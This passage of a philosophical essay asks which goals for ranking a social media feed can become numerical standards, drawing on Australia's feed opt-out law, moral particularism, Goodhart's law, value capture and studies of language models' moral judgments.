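The survey was in another country and asked about a slightly different choice, so these figures only illustrate how a company could report that most users had stayed with the algorithm even if most of those with a preference wanted to get rid of it. Most of the experts consulted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred a default without algorithmic recommendations, and one questioned how many passive users would opt out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saw the law's purpose differently, and said "that's up to them" of people who want to keep scrolling through bad news.

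Design also matters, because fewer users will use an option that takes six taps to find than one on the opening screen, even though both give them the same legal right. The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes platforms offer an option to switch off profiling, but regulators complained that some had not made it simple enough to use.

Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have often said that users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less with them. Lower engagement counts against these feeds only if engagement is the standard. A parliament that wants people to spend less time scrolling could count the same fall as a success.

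The law's procedure does well by Schroeder's test, because elected representatives made the decision, but less well by Alexandrova's. The government said it would seek comments on the draft from platforms, industry bodies, civil society organisations and advocates, a list that does not include a representative sample of users. The final law came only five days after a parliamentary committee's report, which Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* dates to 20 November, and an industry group complained that the process had been rushed.

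The feed choice is also the less contentious part of the act. The rest requires companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and critics object that the law leaves "harm" too vague. The American ambassador warned that companies would remove lawful posts to avoid large fines. For users under 18, the law names some types of harmful content, such as posts that promote eating disorders or encourage hostile attitudes towards women. The 97 votes in the House don't settle whether a particular joke encourages hostility, so someone will still have to decide.

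### Who chooses the procedure?

Before each of these procedures began, someone decided that users should choose individually, that two sides should count equally, or that parliament should set the default. That decision is itself a value judgement, as Alexandrova said of rules for resolving disagreements about well-being. If a value judgement needs a fair procedure to justify it, the choice of procedure seems to need another procedure, and so on without end.

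The choice can also determine the result. Suppose 100 residents rank three definitions of an informative post: it is new to the reader, it is useful to her, or an official source has verified it.

| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | New | Useful | Verified |
| 35 | Verified | Useful | New |
| 25 | Useful | Verified | New |

If the definition with the most first choices wins, the residents adopt "new". If the top two go to a run-off, the 25 who prefer "useful" switch to "verified", which beats "new" by 60 to 40. But if the definitions compete in pairs, "useful" wins, beating "new" by 60 to 40 and "verified" by 65 to 35. Three reasonable voting rules produce three winners from the same opinions, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule is perfect in every case. An operator who saw the rankings before announcing the voting rule could choose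 the rule that gave him the definition he liked.

He can prevent that abuse by fixing the rule in advance. He can also apply Alexandrova's second rule to procedures. If one definition wins under all three voting rules, the residents don't need to agree on which rule is best. And people who disagree about a standard often do agree about how to choose it, just as two football teams want different results but accept the same referee. Then the regress doesn't start, because nobody disputes the procedure.

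A resident may object to the procedure itself, saying that the vote should have included people downstream or that the operator wrote the list of definitions himself. The method of reflective equilibrium suggests answering her by judging the procedure partly by its results, and the results partly by the procedure. If a vote by the whole town leaves the people in the caravan park without warnings, that is a reason to reconsider who should vote or what a vote may decide. This method may not bring everyone to the same view, but it doesn't require an infinite series of votes.

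The objection does refute the claim that a fair procedure avoids value judgements. Schroeder excludes racist values before he consults the public, and Alexandrova expects trust only from people whose views are "admissible in a democracy". Both therefore start from a commitment to treating people as equals, which they do not put to a vote. Someone who rejects that commitment will not accept the procedure, and repeating it will not persuade them.

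People who share the commitment can accept a decision without thinking it correct. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the new act an attack on free speech and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. Until then, he can consistently recognise the act as law and argue that it is wrong. An operator could let residents do the same by publishing the vote, the objections and the date of the next review, so that those who wanted the depth of the water in each street know when they can raise it again.

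## Which goals resist numerical standards, and why?

The residents by the river can vote on whether a warning should give the depth of the water, because anyone can check whether it does. Writing a rule that makes a feed kind would be harder. Suppose they decide that nobody whose house has just flooded should see articles about floods. The next day the council announces that flooded households have until Friday to claim compensation, and hiding an article about the deadline would be cruel. So the residents make an exception for articles that offer help, but a builder who overcharges for repairs can then reach those households by presenting his services as help.

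More exceptions might eventually fix this, or perhaps no rule can capture kindness. Other goals resist standards for different reasons. People may never agree on what counts as balanced news, and a score for useful posts may stop working once writers know about it. The operator needs to know which difficulty he faces, because a more detailed rule might handle the builder's case but would not end a dispute about balance.

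### Judgement that no rule captures

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that rules cannot capture what a kind person knows. Such a person reliably notices what a situation requires of her. She has to recognise when fairness matters more than sparing someone's feelings, because sometimes one person will be upset by something that another has a right to, and every other virtue requires similar judgement. McDowell thought that however carefully she wrote this down as rules, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong.

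McDowell rejected the idea that anyone who acts consistently must be following some rule, even if she can't state it. He used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. His answers up to 1,000 all fitted the instruction, so a person's correct answers never prove that some inner mechanism guarantees the next one. McDowell concluded that we don't need such a mechanism to make sense of consistency in arithmetic, and shouldn't demand one for kindness.

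This argument rebuts the claim that there must be a rule for kindness, but it doesn't show that there is none, since "add 2" is itself a good rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) also points out that arguments of this kind would apply wherever people use concepts. If so, they cannot explain why kindness is harder to measure than length. The long record of rules that needed another exception is better evidence for McDowell's view.

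Jonathan Dancy argued for holism about reasons, the view that a fact can count for an action in one situation and against it, or not at all, in another. A remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason not to. Likewise, a joke's being funny may be a reason to show it in a feed in some situations but not in others.

Holism does not rule out a formula, though. Let h be 1 if a post is funny and 0 if it isn't, and let g be 1 if the reader is grieving and 0 if she isn't. A ranking rule could add

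h × (1 − 2g)

to the post's score. A funny post then gains a point with most readers and loses one with a grieving reader. Humour changes direction with the context, just as Dancy said, and the rule still fits on one line. He replied to objections of this kind that any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents". He could also point to a widow who would love to see a joke her husband used to tell. Whether the list of such contexts ever ends is what the two sides really disagree about.

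Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argued that there has to be a pattern. In outline:

1. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples.
2. They then apply these words to new cases, and others can follow what they mean.
3. They could not do this unless the cases had something in common that a description could pick out.
4. So there is a pattern, even if nobody has managed to state it.

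In their example, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. When we learn that she did it to save a life, we decide that she was right, and when we learn that many more people died as a result, we change our minds again. Each new verdict follows new descriptive information. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) offers a limited defence of the opposite view, that the actions a moral word covers may have no natural feature in common.

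### Does a trained classifier support either side?

Dancy rejected the argument from learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He suggested that artificial neural networks, programs that adjust many internal weights until their answers match a set of examples, might show how someone could learn to tell right from wrong without moral rules.

Marcello Guarini tested this idea with a small network. Each case described who acted, whether that person killed or let die, the motive and the result. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It rejected "Jack kills Jill", although no training case described a killing without a motive or a result. It accepted a case in which an unspecified action freed Jill from a burden that had been forced on her. It rejected a case in which she killed to escape the burden, but its internal representation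 of that case was closer to those of the permitted cases than to those of the forbidden ones.

Guarini explains that killing always counted against an action and escaping a burden always counted in favour, though by varying amounts. People can put this pattern into words, which counts against Dancy. But Guarini chose the features and supplied the verdicts, so the network's tidy pattern may only reflect how tidy the examples were.

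A pattern could also exist but be too long for anyone to use. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with. A principle that filled 1,000 volumes would not be surveyable, but a computer might be able to apply it. One operating system already has over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about 1,000 books. A large classifier is a rule of this sort. An operator could run it on every post, but he couldn't give a user its millions of weights as his reason for hiding her post.

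Larger systems do learn something from people's moral verdicts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a program called Delphi on such verdicts in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). It distinguished helping a friend, which is good, from helping a friend spread fake news, which is not, and it generalised well to new situations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can read moral categories from a language model's internal activity with a simple linear formula. Both results suggest that people's moral talk has a learnable pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. But neither shows that the verdicts are right, and critics of Delphi quoted in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) made that point about any average of moral judgements.

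It is less clear that the models have learned the pattern that people follow. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum. Trivial edits changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it changed when a model judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the facts unchanged, changed the verdict 24.3 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

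Models and people also respond differently to changes that should matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) added details to dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, and compared the responses of 22 models and 132 people. People became more willing to break the rule when the text spelled out the good consequences, described the suffering vividly or put someone close to them in danger. Closeness had the largest effect on people, while most models responded most strongly to the consequences. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers as they did. The human survey covered only 20 dilemmas, but the finding is a reason not to judge a classifier by its score on a fixed set of cases.

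Test results can't settle whether McDowell is right. A better model might avoid these failures, and even a perfect score wouldn't refute him, since the man who was adding 2 also had a perfect score up to 1,000. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, deny that any machine-learning system could have practical wisdom, because practical wisdom is by definition not a matter of rules or generalisations. No experiment could show them wrong on that definition, so an operator can't use it to work out how often a classifier will make unkind choices. He can find that out only by checking its choices against the judgement of people he trusts.

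### Why people may never agree on "balanced news"

A goal can also resist a standard because people have several rules for it and each group defends its own. W. B. Gallie described such goals in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), with art, democracy and social justice among his examples. He listed seven conditions, which apply to "balanced news" as follows:

- **It praises.** To call a bulletin unbalanced is to complain about it.
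- **It is complex.** Balance involves the choice of stories, the time each side gets, the tone and the accuracy.
- **People can weigh its parts differently.** Some put equal time first, and others put the state of the evidence first.
- **It is open to change.** In 2011 a review for the BBC Trust criticised the broadcaster for giving too much attention to marginal opinions about science. Equal time had come to look like a fault.
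- **Each side knows that others contest its use.** Editors defend their idea of balance against critics they have heard many times.
- **The rival uses go back to an example that all sides respect.** This is doubtful for news, though people might point to a court that hears both parties.
- **The competition helps to keep the ideal alive or improve it.** The argument about science coverage arguably did.

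The shared-example condition matters because without it, the two sides may be using one word for two things. Balanced news clearly meets the first five conditions and arguably meets the other two.

Suppose a user will see ten posts about the new flood barrier. The town has 700 supporters and 300 opponents, and nine out of ten engineers think the barrier will work.

| Idea of balance | Posts for the barrier | Posts against |
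|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 5 | 5 |
| Space in proportion to public support | 7 | 3 |
| Space in proportion to expert opinion | 9 | 1 |

Anyone can check a feed against any of the standards. A feed with seven posts supporting the barrier is balanced by one standard and biased in opposite directions by the others. More data about the town would not settle which standard to use, because nobody disputes the figures.

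The best reply to Gallie is that a long dispute may have a right answer that one side has missed, as the centuries-long dispute about the shape of the solar system did. Gallie's conditions describe how people argue, so they can't show that no argument will ever succeed. For some questions, one interpretation of a disputed word is plainly better than another. Few editors, for example, would give equal space to someone who denies that a river exists. The operator of a news feed can also describe it without using the disputed word. If he says that his feed gives equal space to each side, a critic can check that and then argue about whether news needs equal space.

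### What happens when a score becomes a target

A good measure might stop being good when the operator uses it. The economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Suppose the operator finds that 100 of 200 posts name a street, and that 80 of those are useful to local readers, compared with 20 of the other 100. He moves posts that name a street up the feed. Writers notice and start naming a street in every post. All 200 posts now name a street and the same 100 are useful, so a street name no longer helps the operator find them.

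In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell added that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more it will corrupt the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Atlanta, for example, the school district set test-score targets, and principals who missed them risked their jobs. In 2011 state investigators reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they had examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed. Staff had erased children's wrong answers and filled in the right ones. The scores no longer showed what the children knew, and children who needed extra help could miss out on it because their results looked fine.

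But officials also used a number to expose the cheating. They counted the answers changed from wrong to right on each sheet, and in some classrooms the count was far too high to be chance. The tendency Goodhart and Campbell described is stronger when people gain more from a higher score and can more easily raise it without doing the work. The operator can use several measures, check a random sample by hand and make less depend on any one score. The operator could also keep the formula secret, but then users could not check or challenge it.

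On social media, the people who respond to the ranking score are mostly those who write the posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, so people learn what spreads and what there is to read gradually changes. He thinks this can reconcile findings that seem contradictory. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 American election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X found that its ranking did shift some opinions. Both experiments studied readers. If writers have already adapted to a ranking, a reader with a chronological feed still sees posts by the same writers, so comparing her with other readers will miss the effect of that adaptation.

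Clementson's article is a commentary, but other evidence supports it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Facebook document about the company's switch to ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions". Staff of one Polish political party had told Facebook that, by their own estimate, the new ranking had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. William Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, and found that those who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later. The tweets alone can't prove that the likes and shares caused the later outrage, but two smaller experiments also suggested that they did.

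An operator who tests a new score on last month's posts will overestimate how well it works, because nobody wrote those posts with the new score in mind.

### When people adopt the score as their own goal

The teachers in Atlanta knew that changing a child's answers taught the child nothing. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in people who no longer notice the difference between a higher score and what the score is meant to measure. In what he calls value capture, someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to follow that version instead. A woman might join a social network to talk with people about her town and end up writing whatever gets the most likes. She hasn't cheated, and she may feel that she is doing better than ever.

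Nguyen argues that an institution's count has to ignore details that matter only to one person, because it must mean the same for everyone. Someone who adopts the count as her goal lets the institution define her aims and loses the chance to adjust them to her own life. If likes replace conversation as her goal, she can't learn from experience that conversation mattered more, because she has stopped paying attention to it.

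But simple numbers help many people. A man who has always meant to walk more may be glad of a step counter without believing that steps are what matters. Parents, schools or churches also influence everyone's values from the start. Nguyen could answer that a parent's advice leaves room for interpretation that a count does not. The walker can check whether the count has become his goal by asking whether he would still go out for his last thousand steps with a fever. Nguyen argues mainly from examples like these, so it remains uncertain how common value capture is.

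It gives the operator a reason to be careful about which numbers he displays. Since 2021 Instagram has let users hide the like counts on their posts. A platform can also hide a count from writers and still use it in ranking. That would make the count harder to adopt as a goal, but it would also make the ranking harder to understand.

### Goals that people reach only by aiming at something else

Some goals become harder to reach when a person aims at them. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster called these "states that are essentially by-products". Trying hard to fall asleep keeps a person awake, and trying to be spontaneous prevents spontaneity. People who set out to impress others often fail because the others can see them trying. These states come about while people are doing something else for its own sake.

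A platform might hope for things such as friendship, trust and authenticity, but it cannot get them simply by asking. Suppose it adds an authenticity score to each profile. A user who rewrites a cheerful remark four times to make it sound unplanned may raise his score, but the remark will be less authentic than the first draft.

By-products such as sleep can still be measured, and laboratories record sleep to the minute. Problems arise when a person uses the measure as a target. In 2017 doctors in the United States described several patients whose anxiety about their sleep-tracker figures may have made their sleep worse. With so few cases, the doctors could not say how often this happens.

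Elster's account also leaves room for indirect methods. A person can't will herself to sleep, but she can darken the room. Another person can sometimes bring about what she can't, as when a comedian makes her laugh. The app's operator is in a similar position. He might keep groups small, show people replies from friends and later ask a sample of users, privately, whether they have made friends through the app. This works best if users don't see the result as a score to improve. Transparency would also be limited, because he would have to publish what he measures without ranking people by it.

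### Goods that a price or a score misrepresents

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) contains a different objection, which would apply even if people agreed on the number and nobody tried to manipulate it. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People value things in different ways. They use a hammer, respect a stranger, love a friend and admire a painting.
2. Each way has its own standards for what to do and feel. Swapping a hammer for a better one is sensible, but swapping a friend for a more useful one shows that he was never much of a friend to you.
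3. A market price treats a thing as something to use, which its owner may exchange for anything of equal price.
4. So to treat a thing as having only a price misrepresents it if people ought to love, respect or admire it.

This objection differs from the claim that values have no common unit. A man could value a friend more than any sum of money and still misunderstand friendship by thinking of the friend as a very expensive possession.

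Suppose a user's feed contains a neighbour's announcement that her husband has died and an advertisement for garden chairs. The ranking system scores the announcement 4.1 and the advertisement 4.3, so the advertisement comes first. Raising the announcement's score to 4.5 would reverse the order, but Anderson's supporters would say the mistake was to treat the two as competing for the same thing. The operator should show the announcement to people who knew the man because they would want to mourn him, regardless of how much attention it attracts.

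Critics of pricing nature make a similar objection. One, quoted by Glynos and Voutyras, called it "by nature debasing" to put a price on something that has none. The best reply is that a price can help protect it. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, putting a money value on the damage helped produce a settlement that paid for ecological protection, prevention and monitoring. Without a figure, a court might have awarded much less. Setting damages also does not give the company permission to spill oil whenever it can afford to pay.

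Anderson's objection is therefore strongest against numbers used to trade one thing for another, and much weaker against counts that are not used this way. For example, the operator could adopt a rule that close friends always see an announcement of a death, and count how often the software breaks it, without assigning a value to the man's death.

### Which goals convert better

Three kinds of goal are easier to turn into standards, because people can accept the standard without agreeing on much else.

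A **minimum floor** requires that something never fall below a certain level. For example, every user on a street that the council has told to evacuate should see the order at the top of her feed within ten minutes. An engineer who puts safety first and a colleague who thinks feeds are for entertainment would rank most posts differently, but both can accept this floor. They only have to agree about one extreme case, where the reasons on one side are very strong, and can leave open how to weigh safety against enjoyment everywhere else. They can also agree for different reasons. The engineer wants to prevent drownings, and the colleague may think that people in danger can't enjoy anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement.

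Somebody still has to choose the floor's level and decide who counts. If the floor requires that 95 per cent of users get the order in time, the missing 5 per cent could be the same people every time, perhaps those with old phones. A floor can also distort behaviour. In 2005 the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described a Texas primary school that the state judged by how many pupils passed a test. Teachers concentrated on children just below the pass mark and gave less help to those far below it. Several floors may also conflict. For example, a feed with ten places cannot guarantee a place to each of twelve kinds of post.

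**Specific prohibitions.** A ban on posts that tell people to drink bleach needs no theory of a good life, because almost every theory condemns such posts. Prohibitions also compete with one another much less than positive goals do. If the operator bans 200 of the thousand posts, he can obey all his prohibitions and still have 800 posts left for ten places. Raters have fewer judgements to make when a prohibition is more exact, so "no instructions to drink household chemicals" is easier to apply than "nothing harmful".

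Even a well-supported prohibition can produce a result that the people who wrote it regret. In September 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack, because it broke the company's rules against child nudity. Hardly anyone wanted to abolish those rules, but Facebook restored the picture after protests. The case fits McDowell's view that any set of moral rules, applied mechanically, will sometimes give results that seem wrong. A platform's operator therefore has to decide who may grant exceptions and what confidence score a classifier must reach before it hides a post. The operator also has to expect people to invent new spellings for banned terms.

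When one option is better on every count, nobody has to say how much each value matters. For example, a new ranking might be more informative, more enjoyable and more civil than the old one. As with partial orderings, the operator can report the result to people who weigh these values very differently.

Such comparisons become rarer as the list of values grows. Suppose there are k criteria, that each is equally likely to favour either feed, and that the criteria are independent and never tie. Feed A wins on all of them with probability (1/2)ᵏ, and so does feed B. The chance that one feed is better on every count is therefore

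2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

If each criterion is equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others, the chance that one option is better on all of them is one in four with three criteria and one in 512 with ten. Real criteria often rise and fall together, which makes clear winners more common, or pull against each other, which makes them rarer. An operator could also get more clear winners by dropping criteria, so the choice of criteria needs to be examined. For example, if the operator of a feed leaves out the effects on a neighbour who is the subject of a rumour, a new version may be better on every listed criterion without being better for her.

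### Sorting the parts of a good feed

"Show each user the posts that will do her the most good" combines several kinds of goals. The operator can separate them and ask what he could check for each.

| Part of the goal | Main difficulty | What the operator could check | What he still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn people in danger | Few people dispute it | Whether evacuation orders reach everyone on the street within ten minutes | Which dangers qualify |
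| Keep out dangerous advice | Few people dispute the clear cases | How many posts on a list of banned instructions get through | What goes on the list, and who grants exceptions |
| Show useful local posts | Writers adapt to the score | Ratings of a fresh random sample each month | What makes a post useful |
| Give balanced news | People defend rival ideas of balance | Whether the posts match a published rule, such as equal space | Which rule to publish |
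| Treat a grieving user kindly | No known rule covers every case | How often a human editor overrules the software | Whether the editor is right |
| Help people make friends | Aiming at it directly can spoil it | Private answers from a sample of users | Which conditions to provide |
| Announce a death | A score makes it compete with advertisements | Whether close friends saw the announcement | Who counts as a close friend |

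A goal can resist numerical standards for more than one reason. If the operator publishes a rule for balance, political parties will adapt their posts to it, just as other writers adapt to a score for usefulness. The difficulty may also depend on how the operator uses the number. Asking a few users about their friendships is fairly harmless, but paying a team by the number of friendships it creates would encourage it to count strangers as friends.

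He can first apply the easier standards, which are the prohibitions and the floors. Both are short enough to publish, and an auditor could verify from the company's records that the feed complied with them. Suppose that on the day of a flood the prohibitions exclude 40 of the thousand posts and the floors fill two of the ten places, one with the evacuation order and one with the announcement of a neighbour's death. That leaves eight places and more than 900 permitted posts. On an ordinary day, when no floor applies, all ten places are open.

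The operator can still use a score in these places, with published weights that some users will reject. He can also have an editor read 50 feeds a week and write down a reason for every post she would move. If she keeps moving flood articles out of the feeds of people who have just lost their homes, he can make that a rule, which she can override when the council's compensation deadline comes up.
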